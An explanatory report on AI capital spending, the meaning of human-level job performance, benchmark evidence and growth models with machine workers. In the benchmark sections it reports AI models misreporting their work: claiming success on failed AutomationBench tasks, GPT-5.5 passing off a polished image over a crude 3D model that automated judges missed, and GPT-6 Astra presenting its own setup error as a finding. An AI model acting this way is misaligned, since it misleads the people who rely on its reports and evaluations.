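# Would AI that matches human workers be economically decisive, and does investing in AI make sense before then?

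## The argument and the spending it concerns

AI capital spending is the money companies put into long-lived equipment for artificial intelligence, chiefly chips, data centres and their power supply. Most of it comes from a few large American technology firms, called hyperscalers because they own most of the world's very large data centres. They use some of the computing power themselves and rent the rest to others, including AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The spending far exceeds what companies now earn from AI. Investors and economists disagree about whether it can pay off, and a common view is that it can only if AI keeps improving until it does jobs as well as people do.

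### Spending and revenue

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) has the clearest series, which uses company filings to track capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together the five spent $155 billion in 2022 and slightly less in 2023. The total rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts available in June 2026 were for $755 billion that year.

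Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their spending plans. The technology investor Charles Fitzgerald, who tallies these figures every quarter, puts the October guidance of the four largest spenders at $720–740 billion in total (Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*). Oracle spent $55.7 billion in its latest full financial year, which ended in May (Stan (2026), *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). That brings the total for the five companies to roughly $776–796 billion. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

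| Firm | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 56 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 776–796 |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher total of $828 billion. That total counts Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, and leaves out Oracle.

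Some of the money in the table has little to do with AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, for instance, and Wachter and Wachter treat the whole $155 billion of 2022 as the level before the boom. On the other side, the table omits smaller owners of data centres, which added about $38 billion in 2025. Microsoft's numbers up to 2025 are for years ending in June, so its jump into 2026 covers more than twelve months. These corrections matter for the exact total, but they do not come close to explaining a fivefold rise. Measured against the US economy, the five firms' spending went from 0.6% of GDP in 2022 to a forecast 2.4% in 2026. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%. (The comparison is rough, since the firms also build abroad.)

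None of the five firms has published a formal spending figure for 2027, but several have told investors to expect a further increase, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the five. Part of this spending will be hard to undo. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald's account of the company's remarks.

Revenue is harder to measure, because the large firms mix AI sales with other cloud and advertising income. Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at Stanford, estimated that since 2024 the five firms and SpaceX have together spent nearly $1 trillion more than they have taken in from AI. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reported their analysis and one by Goldman Sachs, which found that AI revenues were still below what the firms need to break even on their capital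 spending. Goldman was more hopeful about the eventual return.

Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, while its cloud business, Azure, took in $33.2 billion, 48% more than a year before (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Azure sells much besides AI, so even a generous estimate of AI revenue is less than the capital spending.

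### What would make the investment worthwhile

A shortfall of this kind is no proof of a bad investment. Firms pay for a data centre before it opens and collect from it for years afterwards, so any fast-growing builder will spend more than it earns for a while. The usual test is net present value: the value today of all the cash an investment will bring in, less its cost. For an investment that costs C and brings in cash flows F₁, F₂ and so on up to year n, when investors require a yearly return of r, it is

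NPV = −C + F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + … + Fₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

The investment makes financial sense when the result is positive.

Suppose a firm spends $100 on chips that last five years and then become worthless, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. If the chips bring in $25 a year after running costs, the firm collects $125 in all. But at that rate of return, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth only about 91 cents today, and a dollar that arrives in five years about 62 cents. The five payments together are worth $94.77 today, so the net present value is −$5.23 and the investors would have done better elsewhere. If the chips bring in $30 a year, the net present value is +$13.72.

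Delay can make the same investment lose money. If customers come slowly and the $30 payments arrive only in years three, four and five, those payments are worth $61.66 today and the firm loses $38.34, even though its product is just as good.

Uncertainty can work the other way. Say there is an 80% chance that the chips earn $20 a year and a 20% chance that AI becomes much more capable and they earn $60. The average is $28 a year, which gives a net present value of about +$6. The firm will probably lose money, and yet the purchase makes sense, provided that 10% is a fair return for so risky a bet. This matters for what follows, because nobody has to be sure that AI will reach human level in order to invest on the chance that it will. (Wachter and Wachter run the test backwards: they assume that the last dollar invested has a net present value of zero, and infer how much more productive AI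 would have to become.)

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the common view has four premises:

1. AI at its present level will not earn enough to repay what firms are spending.
2. AI that matched human workers would create enough value to repay it.
3. Investors would keep enough of that value.
4. The value would come before the equipment loses its worth and the money runs out.

On this argument, the investment makes sense only if AI keeps improving fast enough toward human-level work. "Human-level" here means doing a whole job, not just some of its tasks, at least as well and as cheaply as a competent employee.

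The "only if" in the conclusion depends entirely on the premise about present AI, which is not quite strong enough to support it. Even if today's AI cannot repay the spending, there is a wide range between it and a system that can take over whole jobs, and something within that range might earn enough. Revenue could also grow without any gain in capability as more firms adopt existing AI, or costs could fall. In October 2026 Meta told investors that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that this would make Muse profitable once revenue had grown.

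Not all the companies spending on AI justify their budgets by pointing to human-level AI. Amazon's executives talk about demand for cloud computing, and believe their cloud business could take in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. Fitzgerald, who counts how often each company mentions superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), found no mentions from Amazon or Alphabet in October. Companies have reasons to sound sober in front of shareholders, so this is weak evidence about what they privately expect. But it does show that there is a case for the spending that doesn't rely on human-level AI, and that anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why that case fails.

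The remaining premises are meant to show that human-level AI would make the investment pay off, but it might not. Competition could push prices down until customers got nearly all the benefit, or the capability could arrive too late for the equipment now being installed. Cummings holds roughly the second view, telling Peck that AI will eventually yield trillions of dollars of profit but "just not in this super-accelerated timeline" that the investments require.

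How late a breakthrough could come and still justify the spending depends a good deal on how long the chips last. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, with expected lives of seven to 40 years. If the breakthrough came in 2034, most of the buildings would still be standing, but most of this year's chips would be past their planned life.

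Some evidence suggests that chips hold their value better than this. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told analysts in September 2026 that every AI chip whose rental contract ended that quarter had been rented again at 20% above the original price, and that most of those chips were at least four years old (reported by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn: 龙, *甲骨文电话会*). But this evidence covers only one quarter, when computing power was scarce, and comes from a seller with an interest in reporting it. If the shortage ended, old chips would have to compete with much better new ones.

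Money could also run short before the chips wear out. Free cash flow is the cash left from a firm's operations after capital spending. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together, it fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count, and in the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft's was positive. The other three are borrowing, which makes the pace of their spending depend partly on how long lenders are willing to fund it.

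### From the $600 billion question to "nothing short of AGI"

Much of the argument's public form comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. In a 2024 essay on "AI's $600 billion question", Cahn asked whether AI could ever earn enough to pay for the data centres of the time, which he roughly estimated would require $600 billion in yearly revenue. Enough ordinary commercial success would have been a satisfactory answer.

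A year later, when companies were discussing data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts, Cahn no longer thought so. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, Cahn (2025) concluded that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. That is close to human-level job performance but not the same, since a machine might do most jobs well and still lack some human abilities.

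In the essay, Cahn praised the growth of ChatGPT, which was then earning about $12 billion a year. To him, Microsoft and Amazon seemed to be building for customers they could already expect. He criticised Oracle, Meta and the data-centre company CoreWeave, whose spending he thought only a bet on AGI could explain. He also considered the objection that computing power is worth stockpiling because it will be valuable whatever happens, and answered that chips lose value too quickly.

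The bet looked especially bad to Cahn in 2025 because he believed AGI was getting further away. His essay cited the modest improvement of OpenAI's GPT-5 over earlier models, and remarks by prominent researchers who seemed to be pushing their forecasts back. That evidence is now out of date. Models improved rapidly over the following year, and sales rose too. Anthropic's annualized revenue was a little over $5 billion when Cahn wrote and passed $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Peck.

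So the capabilities look more likely to arrive than Cahn supposed. Whether the spending depends on them is a separate question, because the spending has also grown. Microsoft and Amazon, the two companies that Cahn credited with the more cautious strategy, plan to spend a combined $390 billion in 2026, more than the $381 billion that all five firms spent in 2025.

### Usefulness, profit and social gain

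Disputes about AI spending often conflate whether AI is useful, whether investors will profit, and whether society gains. A commenter on Cahn's essay, for example, assumed that AI agents would raise world output by 3% and cut wage costs by 1%, calculated a gain of more than $3 trillion a year, and concluded that this could justify $1 trillion of annual spending. The assumptions may be reasonable, but the gain goes to the whole world economy, and data centre owners can repay their lenders only with the part that customers pay them.

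An AI tool can help with a task without changing the results of the firm that pays for it, at least at first. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing and other work tasks to 453 college-educated people and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those who had it took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. Wells also reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Just under 70% of their firms used AI, and 89% reported no effect on productivity.

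A useful product can be a poor investment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, has compared it with the airlines, which are useful but have small margins, intense competition and high expenses (Fortune, 2026). In Meta's latest results, revenue was 26% higher than a year before, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that "our investments are paying off". But in the same quarter, costs rose by 68% and operating income fell by 37% (Meta, 2026). Large legal settlements account for some of that, so AI is not responsible for the whole fall, but rising sales do not show whether the investment is profitable.

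AI could benefit society even if its investors lost money, provided competition passed the benefits on to customers as low prices. Society could also do badly while investors prospered. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described three possible outcomes in a February 2026 speech that Wells summarises: wide adoption with few workers displaced, rapid adoption with heavy job losses, and little adoption, with economic hardship and returns that never come. Investors might be equally pleased with either of the first two. Wells notes that in the third, the losses could spread through pension funds and insurance companies to people who never chose to invest in AI.

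## What it means for AI to match human job performance

David Cahn concludes that only AGI could justify the spending, but that conclusion doesn't specify what AGI would have to do at work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, but adds that this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of their many tasks. An employer who wants to know whether AI could replace someone therefore needs a standard based on the job itself.

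### The standard

AI matches human job performance when it can do the whole job as well as a competent employee, at no higher cost, for months and not just in a trial. A competent employee is someone the employer would be content to keep, who may be far from the best in the profession.

A job is more than a list of tasks. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as preparing a price quotation. A worker also decides what to do next, notices when something has gone wrong and deals with unexpected situations. Job descriptions tend to leave these things out, so they can make a job look easier to automate than it is.

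Work can be good on average and still be unreliable. Suppose an AI bookkeeper prepares 100 sets of accounts. Ninety-five are better than a person would have produced, but each of the other five includes an invented payment. The AI's average quality may well be higher than the person's, but the firm can't safely use any of the accounts until somebody finds the five bad ones. An employee whose work is slightly worse on average, but who flags doubtful figures, could be worth more.

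Matching a worker on quality also doesn't guarantee a match on cost. The employer pays for the AI, for the time people spend instructing and checking it, and for the mistakes that get through. Employees need supervision and make mistakes too, so the fair comparison, for the same output, is

A + Sₐ + Mₐ ≤ W + Sₕ + Mₕ

Here A is the cost of running the AI, W is the employee's pay and overheads, S is the cost of supervision, and M is the cost of mistakes. The small letters stand for AI and human. A low hourly price for AI work doesn't by itself show that the AI costs less than an employee, because supervision may cost more than the computing. A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI and computing that does the work of one full-time employee.

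### Hard cases

Suppose an AI system can do the tasks that fill 38 of an analyst's 40 weekly hours, or 95%, but a person has to check everything it does and do the other two hours of work. If checking takes a third as long as doing the tasks, it adds about 12.7 hours, so the week's work takes 14.7 hours of human time instead of 40. One person could cover the work of nearly three analysts. But if the checker has to go back to the sources and redo the calculations, checking might take 90% as long as doing the tasks. The total is then 36.2 hours, and the firm has saved less than a tenth of the labour before paying for the AI.

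Neither version meets the standard, since the job still needs a person, yet one of them is worth a great deal and the other almost nothing. The figure of 95% is the same in both. (The standard doesn't require AI that nobody checks. Firms review their employees' work, and AI that needs no more review than a competent person passes on this point.)

Suppose a system beats experts at mathematics but cannot learn how a particular firm works, including which customers get credit, who has to approve a change, and what the firm has decided in the past and why. It might meet the standard as an outside consultant who receives self-contained problems but fail it in almost any permanent job, because extra ability in one part of a job doesn't make up for failure in another part that the job depends on. The AI should be compared with an employee who has had a few months to learn, since new employees aren't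 much use in their first week either. Any method of learning counts, including rereading all the firm's documents before every task.

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) provides a little evidence on how AI copes with a firm's own way of doing things. It tests AI agents (systems that carry out many-step work with software tools) on problems in private code licensed from real companies, where a change to billing or tax calculations has to fit the company's own rules. The best performer in September, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. However, the test has only ten tasks, and the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar conventions and how much from hard programming.

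AI that does all remote work but no physical work would meet the standard for a translator but not for an electrician. It could take over a nurse's records and scheduling, but not the rest of the job. The standard therefore applies to each job separately, and "AI matches human workers" means that AI meets it for some share of all jobs. Whether automating remote jobs alone would transform the economy is a separate question, which depends on how much other output has to wait for physical work.

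### Tests on finished pieces of work

Most tests of AI on job-like work use separate assignments, which are much easier to grade than a whole job. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, has 240 freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files and must produce finished work, which human evaluators compare with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

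When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 results of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which is about 38 projects. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best rate today is probably higher.

The AI models often failed because their work was poorly finished. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone in place of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5's design was far better than those of earlier models, but the rounded prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. In another project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

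An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch that trick, and automated judges often don't open it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on earlier models. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while humans gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It still put the models in roughly the right order. Automated grading may be good enough to show which model is better, while making all of them look much closer to professional standard than they are.

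The agents worked under generous conditions, with up to 24 hours and $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI to criticise their drafts. But the automation rate measures only quality, and doesn't compare the AI's cost with the freelancer's fee. The projects lean toward design and media, and each ends at delivery. Nobody changes the brief halfway through, and the agent has no colleagues to keep informed.

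AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval. It uses tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes some of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to turn a spreadsheet of prices into a quotation that meets international health standards. In another, a government service representative answers an inquiry about a retirement savings plan.

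GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval by February 2026, when Epoch AI published Anson Ho's essay *How close is AI to taking my job?*, but it scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. These results can both be right because the AI usually receives the material it needs for GDPval's tasks and knows what kind of document to produce, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require professional software and a finish that a client would pay for. Ho gives a similar explanation for why the economic effects were still small. Tests have to use clean tasks with clear endings if researchers are to run them quickly and often, and much real work isn't like that.

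### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task AI can complete. Its best-known figure is the time horizon, the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers first record how long experts take over each task. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%. The usual curve has the form

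P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours (more than three working days) on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

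Succeeding half the time is a low bar for an employee, however. If b is 1, a round number chosen for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 99% figure extrapolates the curve further than the data support, but it shows how much the length of task a model can handle depends on the reliability a job needs.

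The trend looks solid, but a steady doubling of the time horizon doesn't have to mean a steady gain in ability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the human experts took. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

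A more serious limit is that most of the tasks are software tasks with answers a computer can check, and developers can train AI intensively on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks METR also tried that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

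Outside software, the time a task takes a person may not be the right measure of its difficulty for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took the professional longer. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Models have been particularly weak at operating ordinary programs by sight, with a mouse and keyboard. Ho cited horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for such work, though they were growing at about the same pace. Performance has improved since then. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

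### Results from real research work

Using figures from its own research, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on models in training but failed in 75% of jobs that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

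These figures come from real tasks, so they are more informative than most test scores. But they cover only work that researchers chose to delegate. People probably delegate what they expect an agent to manage, so the share of all research work that agents could do is likely lower. OpenAI is also an unusually favourable setting, because its researchers know the models well and spend freely on them.

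Even so, agents at OpenAI failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR found that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The lengths estimated from METR's trend are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. The METR figures in this comparison are extrapolated from models' scores on other tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain. One would expect AI to handle shorter tasks inside these companies if real work is messier than test tasks, with shifting goals and unwritten context.

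OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", the company's term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system is remarkable, but people still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and both are part of a researcher's job.

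### From separate tasks to a job

Success on separate tasks overstates performance of a job partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a piece of work has 20 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the AI gets each step right 98% of the time. If one error spoils the result and errors are independent, the chance of success is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time fails a 20-step task about a third of the time. It completes a 100-step task only about 13% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time over 20 steps, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

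The same arithmetic applies to people, who rarely get 98% of anything right the first time. They manage because they notice and fix many of their errors. If the AI caught and fixed half its mistakes, each step would be 99% reliable and the whole task would succeed about 82% of the time. Noticing mistakes is therefore nearly as important as avoiding them, and AI has been bad at noticing its own. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests whole workflows that run across several business programs. In one analysis of older models, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%.

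Firms can change the chain of steps by adding automatic tests between them, or by having several agents try the same step and comparing the answers. AI may therefore be able to do some jobs after reorganisation that it can't do as they are organised now, and tests that copy the human version of the work will miss this.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results on the points they would assess in an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was happy to hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%.

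A colleague would have rejected each of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an allowance of text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and had plenty of examples to learn from, but its chart was cluttered, while a human designer's was clean and simple. However, Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the average down, so the 65% understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

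Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general AI capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard. Epoch is one small research organisation with exacting editors, and an insurance office or a call centre might be easier to satisfy.

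The ORGWorld benchmark tests something closer to a whole job. It puts AI agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. Human employees have bad days too, so the importance of these failures depends largely on how much harm a failed day does.

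Automating some tasks also changes what the rest of the job involves. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, which staff used to prepare for by thinking up questions. If AI wrote better questions, the staff would still have to understand them, listen to the guest and ask a good follow-up on the spot. Ho advises distrusting any forecast that reduces a job to "just" some task and then predicts when AI will do that task, because people often discover the next obstacle only after removing the last one.

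### Forecasts

Even a narrow forecast can look wrong and then right again within a year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her prediction much too conservative. In November, METR's figure was 27 hours, close to her original prediction. This comparison is loose because METR had added harder tasks by then. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours.

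In February, Ho forecast when AI would be able to do three tasks from his own job. He gave it an even chance of rebuilding a complicated interactive website by late 2027, of moving a finished article from Google Docs onto two websites by mid-2028, and of writing a good article, with two rounds of comments, by around the end of 2028. The order is odd by human standards, since rebuilding the website would take a person days and moving the article takes Ho about two hours. He thought his job would last several years beyond 2028.

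Forecasts for AI in general are further apart. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate of 65% that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, the news site Digg reported. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates from a panel it polled in April and May. Assuming the milestone comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) in 2047.

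Much of this difference may come from the definitions. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both forecasts could therefore be correct. The panel also answered before the July results on the Remote Labor Index, and some members might give earlier dates now.

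Matching human job performance requires more than Legg's milestone in some ways, because it also depends on cost, reliability and a particular employer's routines. It requires much less than the institute's milestone, because a competent employee is easier to match than a top professional, and AI can match workers in one occupation long before it matches them in all. For many desk jobs, AI could therefore reach this level at any point between the two forecast dates.

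## Why AI that could replace workers would raise growth

If AI matches people in most jobs, it could speed up growth because the supply of chips can grow much faster than the supply of workers. Epoch AI points out that the stock of AI chips can double in a year, while the human population cannot. If a set of chips could do a person's whole job, the workforce would grow at the pace of chip production.

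According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, while electricity, cars and computers arrived. AI would be economically decisive if it could, by itself, raise growth well above anything rich countries have experienced. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a stricter test in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calling growth explosive when world output rises by at least 30% in a year.

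### Output, capital and labour

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs. The most common one has two inputs, capital and labour, and a term for how well the economy uses them:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is a year's output, K is the value of machines, buildings and other capital, and L is the number of workers. A is technology in a broad sense, so a higher A means more output from the same inputs. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital. If a is 1/3, 10% more capital raises output by about 3%, and 10% more workers raise it by 6% to 7%. Doubling both capital and the number of workers doubles output.

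The exponent *a* can also represent automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats production as a long list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and *a* as the share done by machines. If machines did every task, *a* would equal 1 and the formula would become Y = AK, which does not include labour.

Take an economy about the size of the United States, with output of $30 trillion a year, capital of $90 trillion and 160 million workers. People save a quarter of output, or $7.5 trillion. Capital loses 5% of its value each year, so $4.5 trillion of the savings replaces what has worn out. The other $3 trillion adds 3.3% to the capital stock, which raises output by only 1.1% because a is 1/3.

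The next year, replacing worn-out machines costs more, and each new machine adds less than the last because the same people have to run more machines. With no change in technology or the number of workers, capital stops growing at about $194 trillion, when replacement uses up all the savings. Output then stays at about $39 trillion, 29% more than at the start. Only more workers or better technology can keep growth going, and savings can't be used to add workers. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that no other input of similar importance is as hard to increase by reinvesting output as labour is.

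### Workers that savings can buy

Now suppose firms can build a machine worker, meaning enough chips and other equipment to do one person's work, for c dollars. L is then the number of people plus the number of machine workers. Once machine workers greatly outnumber people, savings can increase both inputs together, and doubling both doubles output, however large the economy already is.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the growth rate of such an economy, and their method works for the example above. Say that machine workers lose 25% of their value a year, because chips age quickly, and other capital still loses 5%. Today's figures fix the technology term:

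A = 30 trillion / ((90 trillion)^(1/3) × (160 million)^(2/3)) ≈ 2,271

A given amount of capital produces the most when two thirds of it is machine workers and one third is everything else, in line with the exponents. Each machine worker then has c/2 of other capital to work with, so the two together cost 1.5c and produce A(c/2)^(1/3) a year. Average depreciation is two thirds of 25% plus one third of 5%, or 18.3%. The economy grows at the rate at which savings add to capital, less depreciation:

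g = 0.25 × A(c/2)^(1/3) / (1.5c) − 0.183

| | Machine worker costs $50,000 | Machine worker costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Other capital per machine worker | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Yearly output per machine worker | $66,400 | $38,800 |
| Yearly output per dollar of capital | $0.89 | $2.59 |
| Savings as a share of capital | 22.1% | 64.7% |
| Depreciation | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Long-run growth | 3.8% | 46.4% |

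Machine workers with identical abilities thus give long-run growth of about 4% a year in one case and 46% in the other. At a cost of about $66,000, savings would only just replace worn-out equipment and long-run growth would be zero. At about $15,500 it would reach 30%. (Since machine workers wear out faster, an economy that held fewer of them would grow a little faster, at about 6% and 47%.)

These are long-run rates, and growth could be much faster at first. One more worker today adds about $125,000 a year to output, so a $50,000 machine worker would pay for itself in under five months. If the $3 trillion that now adds to ordinary capital were spent on machine workers instead, it would buy 60 million of them and raise output by 24% in a year. Growth would then slow as machine workers became plentiful compared with the buildings and equipment they need. The 24% figure assumes the chip industry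 could supply them at a constant price, which is doubtful because $3 trillion is nearly four times what the five largest spenders are investing in 2026.

If the same machine worker cost $500,000, it would lose $125,000 of value in its first year, the same amount it would add to output, so nobody would build one. The cost of AI workers therefore matters as much as their ability.

### What a worker-equivalent might cost

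Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost of hardware that could match one worker from the amount of computing the human brain does. If the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and AI software could use computing as efficiently, that hardware cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. They calculated that an economy that saves 20% of its output would reach explosive growth at almost exactly that cost, though they left out depreciation. With a higher estimate of the brain's computing, 10¹⁶ operations a second, the hardware would cost ten times as much, and explosive growth would be unlikely at those prices. Physical jobs would also need robots, and an industrial robot cost about $100,000.

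In 2025, Epoch AI instead counted tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and compared this with how much people think in a working day and how many tokens GPT-5 used on tasks of known length. It arrived at about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. OpenAI ran them on computing power equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At $30,000 a chip, the price Erdil and Besiroglu use, each digital worker would cost about $2,000, with a range from $50 to $36,000. The brain method gives only about 100,000 workers from the same chips, at $144,000 each.

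The Epoch figure covers only tasks that AI could already do, and it leaves out buildings and power. AI that could do whole jobs might need much more computing per worker. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a system that is too expensive at first might not stay expensive for long.

The supply of AI hardware is growing too. Another estimate in the same collection, from October 2026, is that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. The top of that range exceeds the 160 million workers in the example. Today's agents can't do whole jobs, but if AI gained that ability, the hardware for a large machine workforce might already exist.

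### AI that does research

Machine workers could also do research and so improve technology (A). Unlike other inputs, a new idea can serve any number of people at once, so a better battery design can improve every battery factory. If extra researchers improve technology while extra workers and capital expand production, doubling all three more than doubles output.

Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu express the condition as

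r + d > 1

where d measures how output responds to all the inputs that savings can buy, and r measures how technology responds to research effort in the long run. Doubling both the inputs and the research multiplies output by 2^(r+d). The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the United States, which means that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%.

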